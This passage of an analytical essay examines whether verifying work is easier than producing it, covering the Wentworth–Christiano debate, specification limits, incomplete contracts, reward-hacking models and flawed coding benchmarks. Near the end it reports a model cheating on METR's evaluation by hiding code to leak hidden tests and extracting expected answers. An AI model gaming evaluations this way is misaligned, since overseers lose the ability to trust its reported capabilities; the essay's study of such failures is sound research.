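He expects AI systems to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. As evidence, he notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about tasks that lack them.

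The Instagram example is also weaker than it looks. A layperson who sees photos load has done an outcome check. Looking at the site doesn't show whether any user could ever open another user's private messages, which requires a method check.

### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the intuition comes from a selected sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so if P is smaller than NP, that shows only that checking is easier than solving among those problems. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

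A producer can choose to write a program it understands, while a verifier has to judge whatever program it is given. The same difference appears with numbers. A producer can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. If someone else supplies a 617-digit number without its factors, nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that it has exactly two.

One commenter replied that checking can never be harder than solving if both parties face the same yes-or-no question and the verifier may choose what evidence to accept. The verifier can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. This is correct, but it only helps a verifier that could have done the work, and people often delegate because they can't do the work themselves.

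Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, replied that a verifier doesn't have to judge every submission. Suppose he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and an agreed definition of "tall", but he can ask for a taller pile instead. If he asks for a program that halts, someone might submit one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one. To decide whether it halts, a verifier would have to decide whether the axioms are consistent, so Christiano would ask for a different program. A program with no loops or recursive calls always halts, and a verifier can confirm that it has none by reading the code once.

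This policy rejects some good submissions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) proposes the same trade-off for programs that check AI-written proofs, which should reject as many invalid proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting at most a small, fixed share of valid ones.

Wentworth answered that a verifier will ask for another submission only if it notices something doubtful. An adversary would look for a submission that the verifier would confidently misjudge. The check must then work for every possible submission, because the adversary chooses which one the verifier sees.

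Christiano agreed that attackers have an advantage, since they can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to examine everything. But he would use AI systems as critics, and in practice it is easy to confirm a correct report of a security flaw. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to confirm. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano responded that software allows an independent test, because anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

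Christiano's argument is convincing for reported flaws in software, because a working attack proves that the flaw exists. It doesn't show that a program has no flaws, since, as another commenter objected, a buyer who fixes each reported flaw still doesn't know whether any remain. Critics can also fail to find a flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported this for obfuscated arguments in debates about physics, where a critic can't make an argument crash the way an attacker can crash a program.

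### Defects that buyers don't look for

Christiano's case for delegation rests mainly on experience. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe much more easily than they could have invented it. People can tell that a programmer has done good work if they can use the software, get clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. These conditions matter because each makes the producer supply something besides the product.

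In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth draws the opposite conclusion from the goods in his house. He believes that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Elsewhere he describes a desk and screen that make him hold his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts hours later, and it takes some investigation to find the cause. Buyers don't pay more for improvements they can't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to make them. Wentworth expects AI systems that do alignment research for people to neglect the same kind of hidden quality. He sees a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most of that research, but doesn't expect it to usually work.

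Some of Wentworth's critics replied that he had changed the claim, since checking can be easier than doing without being easy. The defects in a keyboard would matter to the comparison only if the buyer could make a better keyboard with less effort than it takes to notice them. Most buyers couldn't, and they are better off with a flawed keyboard than with none. Wentworth's examples therefore don't refute the claim that checking is easier than doing, but they do show why that may not be enough for something like a safety system, where a hidden defect could be fatal.

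Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers may miss things. If missing an error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under that penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Suppose a contractor gains $1,000 by cheating undetected and loses $10,000 if the manager catches him. He loses money on average by cheating if she catches more than one fraud in eleven. This protects her only if the contractor cares about the penalty and she can survive the frauds she misses.

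Seeing the final outcome may not help either. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of a product, and the product fails if any part is faulty. If each worker succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the product works about 37% of the time. After a failure, the probability that a particular worker made a mistake rises from 1% to only about 1.6%. Finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

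Wentworth argues that formal verification doesn't solve this, because stating what he wants from an app in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,006 competitive-programming problems, each with code, a formal specification and a proof that the code satisfies it. The median problem has 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models tested, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. Given correct code and a correct specification, it produced a valid proof 13.82% of the time. On a sample of 200 problems, its success rate for proofs rose to 48.5% after up to ten rounds of corrections based on the proof checker's error messages.

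The specifications are slightly shorter than the code, but they are much harder for the models to write. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing a requirement is itself generation. The general principle that checking is easier than doing therefore gives no reason to expect it to be easy. These problems also came with precise descriptions in English, whereas someone who orders an app usually has to work out what they want first.

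Wentworth claims that most real-world problems are outside NP. His example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He can't write a program that would recognise the right choice, even with unlimited computing power. Another commenter replied that this isn't a problem in the complexity-theory sense. Counting the assignments that make a formula true is probably outside NP, but it can be done slowly by trying them all, whereas nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the refrigerator. If the buyer could write a quick formula that scored each model by his values, a computer could score all 200 refrigerators in a shop and pick the highest, which would put the problem in P.

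This reply weakens both sides' use of complexity theory. When nobody has defined a task formally, whether checking is easier than doing depends on how well the principal, the person the work is done for, can recognise what they want. Neither the conjecture that P is smaller than NP nor the halting problem settles the question for such a task.

### Four different claims

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate four claims that people express in the same words.

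| Claim | What supports it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a solution to an NP problem is easier than finding one | Checking is fast by definition, and finding is slow for some NP problems if P is smaller than NP | Nobody has proved that P is smaller than NP, and many NP problems are easy to solve |
| Checking any submission is easier than producing a good one | Some tasks have a fast test for every submission, such as Sudoku | False in general: it is easy to write a program that halts, but impossible to decide whether every program does |
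| Checking a submission with a certificate is easier than producing both | The verifier can require a certificate it is able to check, and reject everything else | Some correct answers have no short certificate, and producing one can cost more than the work itself |
| Checking everything the principal cares about is easier than doing the work | People successfully buy software, goods and research that they couldn't produce | No theorem supports it, and principals overlook defects or can't state what they want |

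Wentworth's halting argument refutes the second claim, and Christiano's policy of asking again relies on the third. Their practical dispute is about the fourth, which certificates don't settle. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software along with machine-checked proofs of it. One routine for deriving encryption keys passed every proof obligation even though some of its elements were transposed. Only weaker checks, such as known test cases, trials with other implementations and human review of the specification, could catch defects of this kind.

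### Measuring the gap

Researchers use "generation-verification gap" in two nearly opposite senses. Usually it means that a model judges answers better than it produces them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) instead uses it for how often a model produces a correct answer that the verifier fails to select, so a large gap means that judging is the weaker skill. If at least one of 100 attempts is right on 90% of questions, and the verifier selects a right one on 60%, this gap is 30 percentage points.

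In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured the gap in its usual sense, between producing an answer and checking one. They asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games played around 2013, and separately asked it to accept or reject proposed scores. The model gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will accept only the right score in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

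These percentages aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would judge half of the proposals correctly but would hardly ever produce the right score. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, the model is at about 0.68 for judging and 0.5 for producing, so it is still better at judging, but by a smaller margin. Its judging would also be too inaccurate to find the right score by proposing scores and testing them. If a game had 1,000 plausible scores and the model accepted 12% of the false ones, it would accept about 120 wrong scores, and it might reject the right one.

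Davidson and colleagues also trained smaller models on invented facts. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and when training moved on to other facts, they could recognise it for longer than they could state it. But when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. In that case, they were better at producing the current answer than at judging proposed answers.

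The results for mathematics depend on how researchers make the comparison. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to difficult problems. Every model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving. However, a verifier that approved every step would be right about all the correct steps and none of the wrong ones, so the two shares would be equal. A higher share for judging therefore shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones, which is a low standard for a verifier.

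*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking helped more on Sudoku and logical formulas than on tasks where checking takes the same knowledge as solving. It gives matrix multiplication as a task with no shortcut for checking, but Freivalds' test can check a product without redoing the multiplication. A model that redoes it has missed an easier method, so measurements of how well models check answers can understate how easy a task is to check.

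*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) supports Wentworth's claim about unnoticed defects more directly. It planted errors in chains of reasoning and asked people and models to find them. The models detected every contradiction and 95.6% of invented facts, but only 28.4% of omissions, which people also found hardest to detect. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but they can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there.

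## Writing down what counts as done

An inspector with a list of the required steps can notice that one is missing. A complete task specification would provide such a list for every possible run, so it could help catch defects that nobody thinks to look for. But it would have to separate success from failure across the whole state space, and for most ways of dividing the states, the shortest description is about as long as a list of all of them.

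### Most success rules are too long to write

Suppose a task has 20 two-valued variables and success depends only on the final state. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible final states. A success rule marks each of them as a success or a failure, so there are 2^1,048,576 different rules.

Whatever language the principal writes in, a computer can store the description as a string of bits. The number of strings with at most L bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^L, which is less than 2^(L+1), and each string describes at most one rule. If L is 1,048,555, there are fewer than 2^1,048,556 descriptions, enough for fewer than one in a million rules. Every other rule needs at least 1,048,556 bits, 20 fewer than a table that gives the verdict for each state. A better language doesn't help, because using short strings for some rules leaves fewer of them for the rest.

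A table that marks each state of 20 binary variables as done or not done takes up only 128 kilobytes, but somebody would have to decide about a million verdicts to fill it. With 60 variables, the table would need 2^60 verdicts. Rules about whole runs have even more cases to cover, since 20 variables already allow 2^60 different runs through three states.

The rules people want tend to be much shorter than a rule picked at random. "The head office and the data centre are connected" fits on one line and, together with the wiring plan, is enough to judge all 2^60 states. A few exceptions add little length, since naming one state of the 60-link network takes 60 bits and naming a thousand takes 7.5 kilobytes. Thinking of the exceptions is harder, which is one reason Wentworth expects a formal specification to take as much work as the code.

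A usable specification therefore exists only if the task is regular, or regular apart from a manageable number of exceptions. The counting argument doesn't determine whether a particular task is regular, but it means a principal has no reason to expect a short rule unless something about the task makes one possible.

### Goal conditions, examples and progress estimates

Principals who can't write the full rule usually write a goal condition that mentions only a few variables. If the manager asks the contractor to get links 1 and 2 working, 2^58 states satisfy her request, and all of them count as equally good, including those in which he took the parts from other links. Adding "and change nothing else" would be too strict, because he may have to switch off a neighbouring link for an hour while he works. If she listed the permitted changes, she would again have to think of every exception.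 She can also choose a simple rule that is stricter than she needs, such as a ban on touching any other link without her permission, and accept that it will hold up some harmless work.

A principal can also give examples of success and failure. If the principal of the 20-variable task labels 1,000 final states, each label halves the number of rules that fit, which leaves 2^1,047,576. For any state she hasn't labelled, exactly half of the remaining rules count it as a success, so the examples alone give no information about it. A test suite has the same weakness, because each test is an example of an input and its expected output.

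Examples become informative once she also limits the length of the rule. Fewer than 2^1,001 rules can be described in at most 1,000 bits. A rule that is wrong on at least 1% of states matches the labels of N randomly chosen states with probability at most 0.99^N. If N is 70,000, then 2^1,001 × 0.99^N is less than 5%, so with at least 95% probability, every rule of that length that matches all the labels is right on more than 99% of states, however many variables there are. If no rule of that length matches all her labels, she needs a longer one.

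She must still judge 70,000 states and accept an error rate of up to 1%. Like every sampling argument, the guarantee also assumes that the labelled states come from the distribution the agent will meet in use. Finding a short rule that fits all the labels may be intractable.

A progress estimate replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Researchers have developed such estimates for belief-desire-intention agents, programs that keep a record of their beliefs about the world, their goals and the plans they have adopted. These agents normally treat a goal as either complete or incomplete. In an earlier proposal, van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith gave each goal a progress measure and a minimum value at which the agent considers the goal satisfied, but they didn't explain in detail how to compute the measure.

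Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, estimate progress toward a goal from the resources the goal requires and the effects its plans should have. In one of their examples, a Mars rover must carry out experiments while meeting a maintenance goal of keeping enough battery charge to return to base. The rover can use the estimates to decide which of two conflicting experiments to continue, or whether a short deadline extension would be worthwhile. It can also use them to predict that finishing an experiment would drain the battery too far, and abandon the experiment before breaking the maintenance goal.

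Harland and colleagues consider each goal without its interactions with other goals. They also leave out incomplete information about the future and assume that the agent's beliefs are generally true. A rover that has spent 80 of an expected 100 units of energy may look nearly finished while its wheels are spinning in sand, unless it revises its estimate of how much energy it still needs. Even an accurate estimate measures progress only towards the written goal, so it misses any side effect that the goal condition leaves out.

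### When nobody can tell whether the output is right

A test also requires some way of telling right outputs from wrong ones, which software testers call an oracle. In complexity theory, the word means a black box that can be queried. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, pointed out that a program may have no oracle, or that finding the correct output may take an impractical amount of effort. This is common because people often write programs to calculate answers they don't already have.

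Suppose a program reads a wiring plan and counts the states in which the head office and the data centre are disconnected. For an irregular plan with 60 links, the manager can't check the answer by counting these states by hand, but she can test the program on a small plan. With two intermediate sites, each linked once to the head office and once to the data centre, there are 16 states, and she can confirm that 9 of them are disconnected. With n such sites, 3^n states are disconnected. A program that stores its count in 32 bits would be right for up to 20 sites and wrong from 21 onwards, so it would pass every test in which she could count the states by hand.

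Weyuker also suggested comparing the output with that of a second, independently written program. But the comparison can miss errors when both programs fail on the same input, as happened in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Testers without an oracle can sometimes check relations between outputs instead, as in the three-setting test of the sealed box.

In practice, testers make do with oracles that are sometimes wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore defines an oracle as a tool that only helps to decide whether a program passed. It distinguishes a miss, where the tester believes a faulty program passed, from a false alarm, where the tester believes a correct program failed. A specification made of tests can be wrong in both ways at once, since some tests may be too strict and others too lenient.

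### Contracts with gaps

Economists have studied the same problem in written contracts. A company might want a contractor's pay to depend on every relevant circumstance, but a court can enforce only a finite document. *Describability and Agency Problems* (Anderlini and Felli, 1993) models such a contract as a procedure for the court to follow. The contractor's action and its outcome are numbers between 0 and 1 written in binary, and each digit records whether the action or outcome has a certain characteristic. The court can read only a finite number of digits, and it uses what it has read to choose which digit to read next. If it reads the same digits in two cases, the pay must be the same.

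The court can see everything in this model, so any gaps in the contract come from the limits of writing. The parties lose almost nothing to these limits if small changes in the action change their gains only slightly. Ten binary digits determine the action to within a thousandth, and twenty to within a millionth. Anderlini and Felli prove that under such continuity assumptions, a written contract can come as close as the parties like to the ideal one.

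The result can fail if the principal's preferences, or the way actions produce outcomes, jump suddenly. Suppose the work is worth paying for only if the action is exactly 1/3, which in binary is 0.010101… without end. However many digits the court reads, it can't distinguish 1/3 from a slightly larger number. In one of the paper's examples, the principal's preferences jump at a point that is hard to specify in a contract. The best written contract then ignores both the action and the outcome, and the parties lose a substantial part of what they could have gained. In another, the jump is in how actions produce outcomes. The parties lose almost nothing, but their contract pays only for the outcome.

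Continuity helps because it makes the early digits matter most. The network's 60 links have no such order. If success meant that an odd number of links were working, the rule would be one line long, but someone who had checked 59 links would still have no idea whether the task was done. A short rule can therefore take a lot of work to apply, and reading only part of the state may not give even an approximate answer.

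Later work found that limits on what can be written don't create gaps in contracts by themselves. In *Incomplete Written Contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1994), the best contract is incomplete only when the parties' way of choosing a contract also has to be a computable procedure. *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (2000) adds a cost for complexity, and the parties leave gaps because filling them isn't worth that cost. This is closer to the manager's situation, since she could write a clause for each of the 34,220 triple failures but would rather spend the time on something else.

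Real contracts often use vague terms instead, and even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases such as "best efforts" and "good faith". AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* describes work by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry that helps explain this by treating the level of detail in a contract as an optimisation problem. A vague phrase leaves the verdict to a person who looks at the case later and has only one run to judge.

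Maskin's *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002) objects that the parties may not need to describe the possible states. He argues that if they are risk-averse and can foresee the probabilities of their possible payoffs, they can do as well as if they had described everything. The company may be unable to list everything that could cut a cable, but it may have a good idea of how likely it is to lose a given amount of money. The argument is weaker for work whose defects stay hidden, because a principal who doesn't notice them may be unable to foresee the losses they will cause.

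*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract. It argues that contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and social norms supply many of the missing terms. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase the contract doesn't mention, because everyone would agree that breaking it was not part of the job. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Someone has to add the missing terms or get the robot to follow the norms people rely on.

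### Effort moves to what the principal measures

An incomplete specification can do more harm when it also determines the agent's reward. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that an agent with several tasks shifts effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out, so a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

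*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems. Its argument that reward hacking is inevitable relies on qualities that the evaluation doesn't score, whereas Nayebi's relied on rare states that random draws would miss.

In their model, the principal cares about N qualities of the work and scores only K of them, where K is less than N. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The principal gives quality i a weight w_i, and the score gives it a weight r_i. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

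- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a quality that the principal scores, and
- (1 − λ)w_i for a quality that she doesn't.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the score, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that no unscored quality gets more effort than the principal would choose. If every quality would get some effort under both the agent's weights and the principal's, each unscored one gets strictly less than the principal would choose, and the total value of the work is lower than it could be. This is because the ratio of the agent's weight to the principal's is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one, so with a fixed budget the agent moves effort away from the unscored ones.

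Suppose the contractor has 100 hours to divide between installing cables and documenting them. The manager values both equally, and each produces value equal to the square root of the hours he spends on it. She would choose 50 hours for each, which gives a total value of 14.1. If she scores only the installation, with λ at 0.5 and all the other weights at 1, he acts as if documentation were worth half as much as installation. He spends 80 hours on installation and 20 on documentation, which reduces the total value to 13.4, a loss of about 5%. If λ is 0.9, he spends about one hour on documentation and the loss is 23%.

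Wang and Huang build the theorem on axioms that they say no alignment researcher should deny. One is that any evaluation compresses N qualities into fewer than N numbers. The axiom allows any method of compression, but their model only allows scoring some qualities and ignoring the rest. If the manager gave a single score equal to the total value of cables and documents, K would be 1 and N would be 2, but the contractor would have no reason to neglect either.

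They anticipate a version of this objection and reply that with a single score, the agent can optimise in only one direction. But if the score measures what the principal wants, that is the right direction. The distortion depends on how accurate the score is, and the number of scores doesn't determine that. A manager who doesn't have the resources to measure every quality could pick one at random after the contractor finishes each job, score only that one and multiply the result by the number of qualities. On average, this score equals the total value. A contractor who maximises the average score and can't predict her choice would divide their effort as she wants. She still needs a way to measure each quality, and there may be none for the ones she cares about most.

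Their second theorem concerns agents that use tools. They assume that each tool adds a quality to evaluate, and that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another. If every pair does, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities the principal can score falls towards zero. That part follows from the assumptions, at least if evaluating each quality uses some minimum amount of the budget.

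Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a fixed share of unscored qualities, but the theorem they rely on, their first, doesn't establish that more gaps always mean more distortion. Suppose the contractor's work has 100 equally important qualities and the manager scores one of them, with λ at 0.5 and all the other weights at 1. The contractor spends 3.9 hours on the scored quality instead of one, and the total loss is only 0.5%, a tenth of what it was with two qualities. Nearly all of his effort goes to qualities that he undervalues by the same factor, so he divides it among them almost as she would. But if the weight of the one score rises to 100, he spends 99 hours on it and the loss is 80%. More tools therefore do the most harm when the few things the principal can measure also become more important to the agent.

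Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, equal to the agent's weight on a quality divided by the principal's, and suggest computing it before deployment to find out which qualities an AI system will neglect. For example, if human raters can't reliably distinguish pleasing answers from correct ones, the score gives too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index predicts flattery. A scored quality with an index above 1 can still get too little effort, although they state that it gets too much. With three equally important qualities and indexes of 5, 1.1 and 0.5, the first takes nearly all the effort, and the second gets less than 5% instead of a third. They suggest testing the theory by giving the same model more tools and measuring the unscored qualities, but they report no such experiment.

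The model also assumes that the scores are correct. Its agent neglects documentation but does install the cables. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go further and make their work harder to evaluate. Recent evaluations of coding models show that an agent can get a good score for work it hasn't done.

### Completion tests that misjudge

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have widely used to measure how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, so they act as a goal condition. Others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards. They check for side effects,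 but only in functions that someone has written a test for.

Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select these 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found that 59.4% of the 138 still had serious faults in the tests, the description or both.

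In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

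The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited, so it corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit chose problems that a model often failed, and it found many tests that reject correct solutions, since such tests make a model fail. It provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, because a model would pass those consistently and they would never enter the sample.

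Passing one of these faulty tests can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it. The model had apparently learned part of the hidden specification from public documents during training, so its success didn't show that it could have solved the problem from the description alone.

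OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives a lower estimate of 15% to 24%, from an audit that counted only tasks judged unsolvable.

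This time the reviewers also looked for lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged these to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that pass rate must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. On those tasks, the model may have satisfied a lenient test with an incomplete fix, or met a requirement that nobody had told it about.

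A model can also cheat on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time people would need for tasks the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

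The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks, relying instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

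The same attempt can be a success under one specification and a failure under another. If the specification is only that the final tests pass, a model that finds out what they contain and satisfies them has succeeded. Someone who wants working software needs the stricter rule, under which the task is unfinished. But a failure under that rule doesn't show that the model couldn't do the work, since it might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been available. The 11.3-hour estimate may therefore understate what the model could do, but it may also overstate what it did, because any cheating METR didn't detect still counts as success.

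## Delegating to a black-box subroutine

A principal who can't write down the right action for every state can instead call a subroutine whenever she needs an action. The subroutine may be a program, a contractor or an AI system, and she may have only black-box access to it. If she checks each output before using it, only that output has to be right, whereas a written rule has to be right in every state that could arise.

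### A written rule and a checked call

Suppose the network manager has to choose a route each morning from the head office to the data centre along working links. She could prepare a table with a route for each of the 2^60 states, or write a general rule for finding one, but either would have to be right for every state in advance. She could instead call a routing program she has never inspected. She then checks that the path it returns joins the two sites and that every link on it is up, which takes at most 60 look-ups. Over ten years she makes about 3,650 calls, so the program could be wrong in nearly all of the other 10^18 states without ever affecting her.

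She has replaced one method check with 3,650 outcome checks. These give her less assurance than a successful method check would, because she discovers a fault only when the program fails, and she then needs another way to get a route. If the program reports that no route exists, she has no path to inspect, but she can ask for a different certificate, a set of sites that includes the head office but not the data centre and has no working link leading out of it.

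Her check needs a specification too. If she forgets that customer data must not cross a rival's premises, she will approve routes that send it there. Checking each call lets her postpone judgement until she has a particular case in front of her, as a vague term in an incomplete contract does. She judges far fewer cases this way, but can still overlook a defect in any of them.

The check also has to come before the output does harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the task properties that matter for delegation, and recommends stricter controls for irreversible tasks. For example, a caller can discard a badly drafted email, but can't take it back once the subroutine has sent it to a customer.

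### What a call costs

Suppose the caller could do the task herself at cost c. A call costs b and a check costs v. The subroutine fails with probability p, the check catches a share q of the failures, and each failure it misses costs L. If the check catches a failure, she does the task herself. Delegation then has an average cost of

b + v + p(1 − q)L + pqc,

and is worthwhile if this is less than c.

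Let c = 100, b = 5, v = 10, p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. If L, the cost of a missed failure, is 500, delegation costs 5 + 10 + 5 + 9 = 29, less than a third of the cost of doing the task herself. If L is 10,000, delegation costs 124, and she should do the work herself. The two options cost the same when L is 7,600.

| Choice | Average cost if L = 500 | Average cost if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task herself | 100 | 100 |
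| Call without checking | 55 | 1,005 |
| Call and check once | 29 | 124 |
| Call and check twice | 34.5 | 44 |

The last row assumes that she runs another check of the same kind on whatever passes the first, and that the two checks miss failures independently. If they tend to miss the same failures, the second adds little. The extra check costs more than it saves when L is 500, but at 10,000 it makes delegation the cheapest choice.

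The formula assumes that the caller never makes mistakes herself. If she fails 1% of the time and L is 10,000, doing the task costs 200 on average, while calling and checking once costs 133. A caller can therefore gain from delegating even high-stakes work if her own error rate is high enough. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the check rejects 10% of good outputs, she redoes some work unnecessarily, which adds 9 to the cost.

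She could call the subroutine again after a failure instead of doing the task herself. When L is 500, this reduces the average cost from 29 to about 22, but only if each attempt fails independently. A program that makes no random choices will return the same wrong answer every time she gives it the same input.

Some callers can't do the task at all, so catching a failure doesn't get them a working result. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, mentions an uncle in the septic business who hired someone to make a simple app for tracking customers. In the comments on LessWrong, an online forum, a reader objected that people can see that software is slow and buggy without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed and said that his uncle had noticed, but couldn't tell which developers were competent and didn't have unlimited money to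 try others. In the formula, q was high, but the uncle had no affordable c.

### Many calls and few checks

In the example, 1% of calls produce a failure that the check misses. As with Wentworth's 100 workers, a task that takes 100 such calls has a 63% chance of at least one undetected error if the errors are independent. To keep that chance below 5%, she needs an undetected error rate of about 0.05% per call. If the subroutine fails 10% of the time, the check would have to catch about 99.5% of failures instead of 90%.

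Calls can multiply without the caller noticing. If a subroutine makes two calls, each of those makes two more, and so on, there are 128 calls at the seventh level. The chance of at least one error also depends on whether calls tend to fail together. If 100 calls each fail 1% of the time, and always on the same occasions, that chance is still 1%, but any failure affects all 100 calls.

A design that tolerates a few errors fails much less often. If the result is still good with up to three wrong parts out of 100, independent errors spoil it only about 2% of the time. If every part depends on the one before, a single error can spoil all the later work, so checking early is worthwhile.

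When checks are expensive, the caller may only be able to check a sample of the outputs. This helps her estimate p, but it doesn't correct failures in the unchecked outputs. Suppose she needs 10,000 outputs, checks 300 at random with a test that catches every failure, and finds none. By the 3/e rule, she can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The checks cost 3,000, or 0.3 per output. At a failure rate of 1%, each unchecked output costs 5 + 0.01L, which is 10 when L is 500 and 105 when L is 10,000. The sample is enough to justify delegation in the first case but not in the second.

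Even in the first case, a 1% failure rate means about 100 bad outputs among the 10,000. The caller must also choose the sample at random after the subroutine has produced the outputs. If the subroutine can predict which outputs she will check, the quality of those outputs is no evidence about the rest. For functions with the right structure, self-correction gives a stronger guarantee by turning a low average error rate into a reliable answer on any chosen input.

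### Trusting a track record

Sometimes the caller has to act before anyone can check the subroutine's output. The calculation might take years to repeat, and her only evidence is how well the subroutine did on earlier calls.

Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. A true mathematical statement follows from anything, so a reasoner obeying this rule would have to be as certain of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary market to define a reasoner that can be uncertain about such facts and improve its estimates as it computes.

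1. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements.
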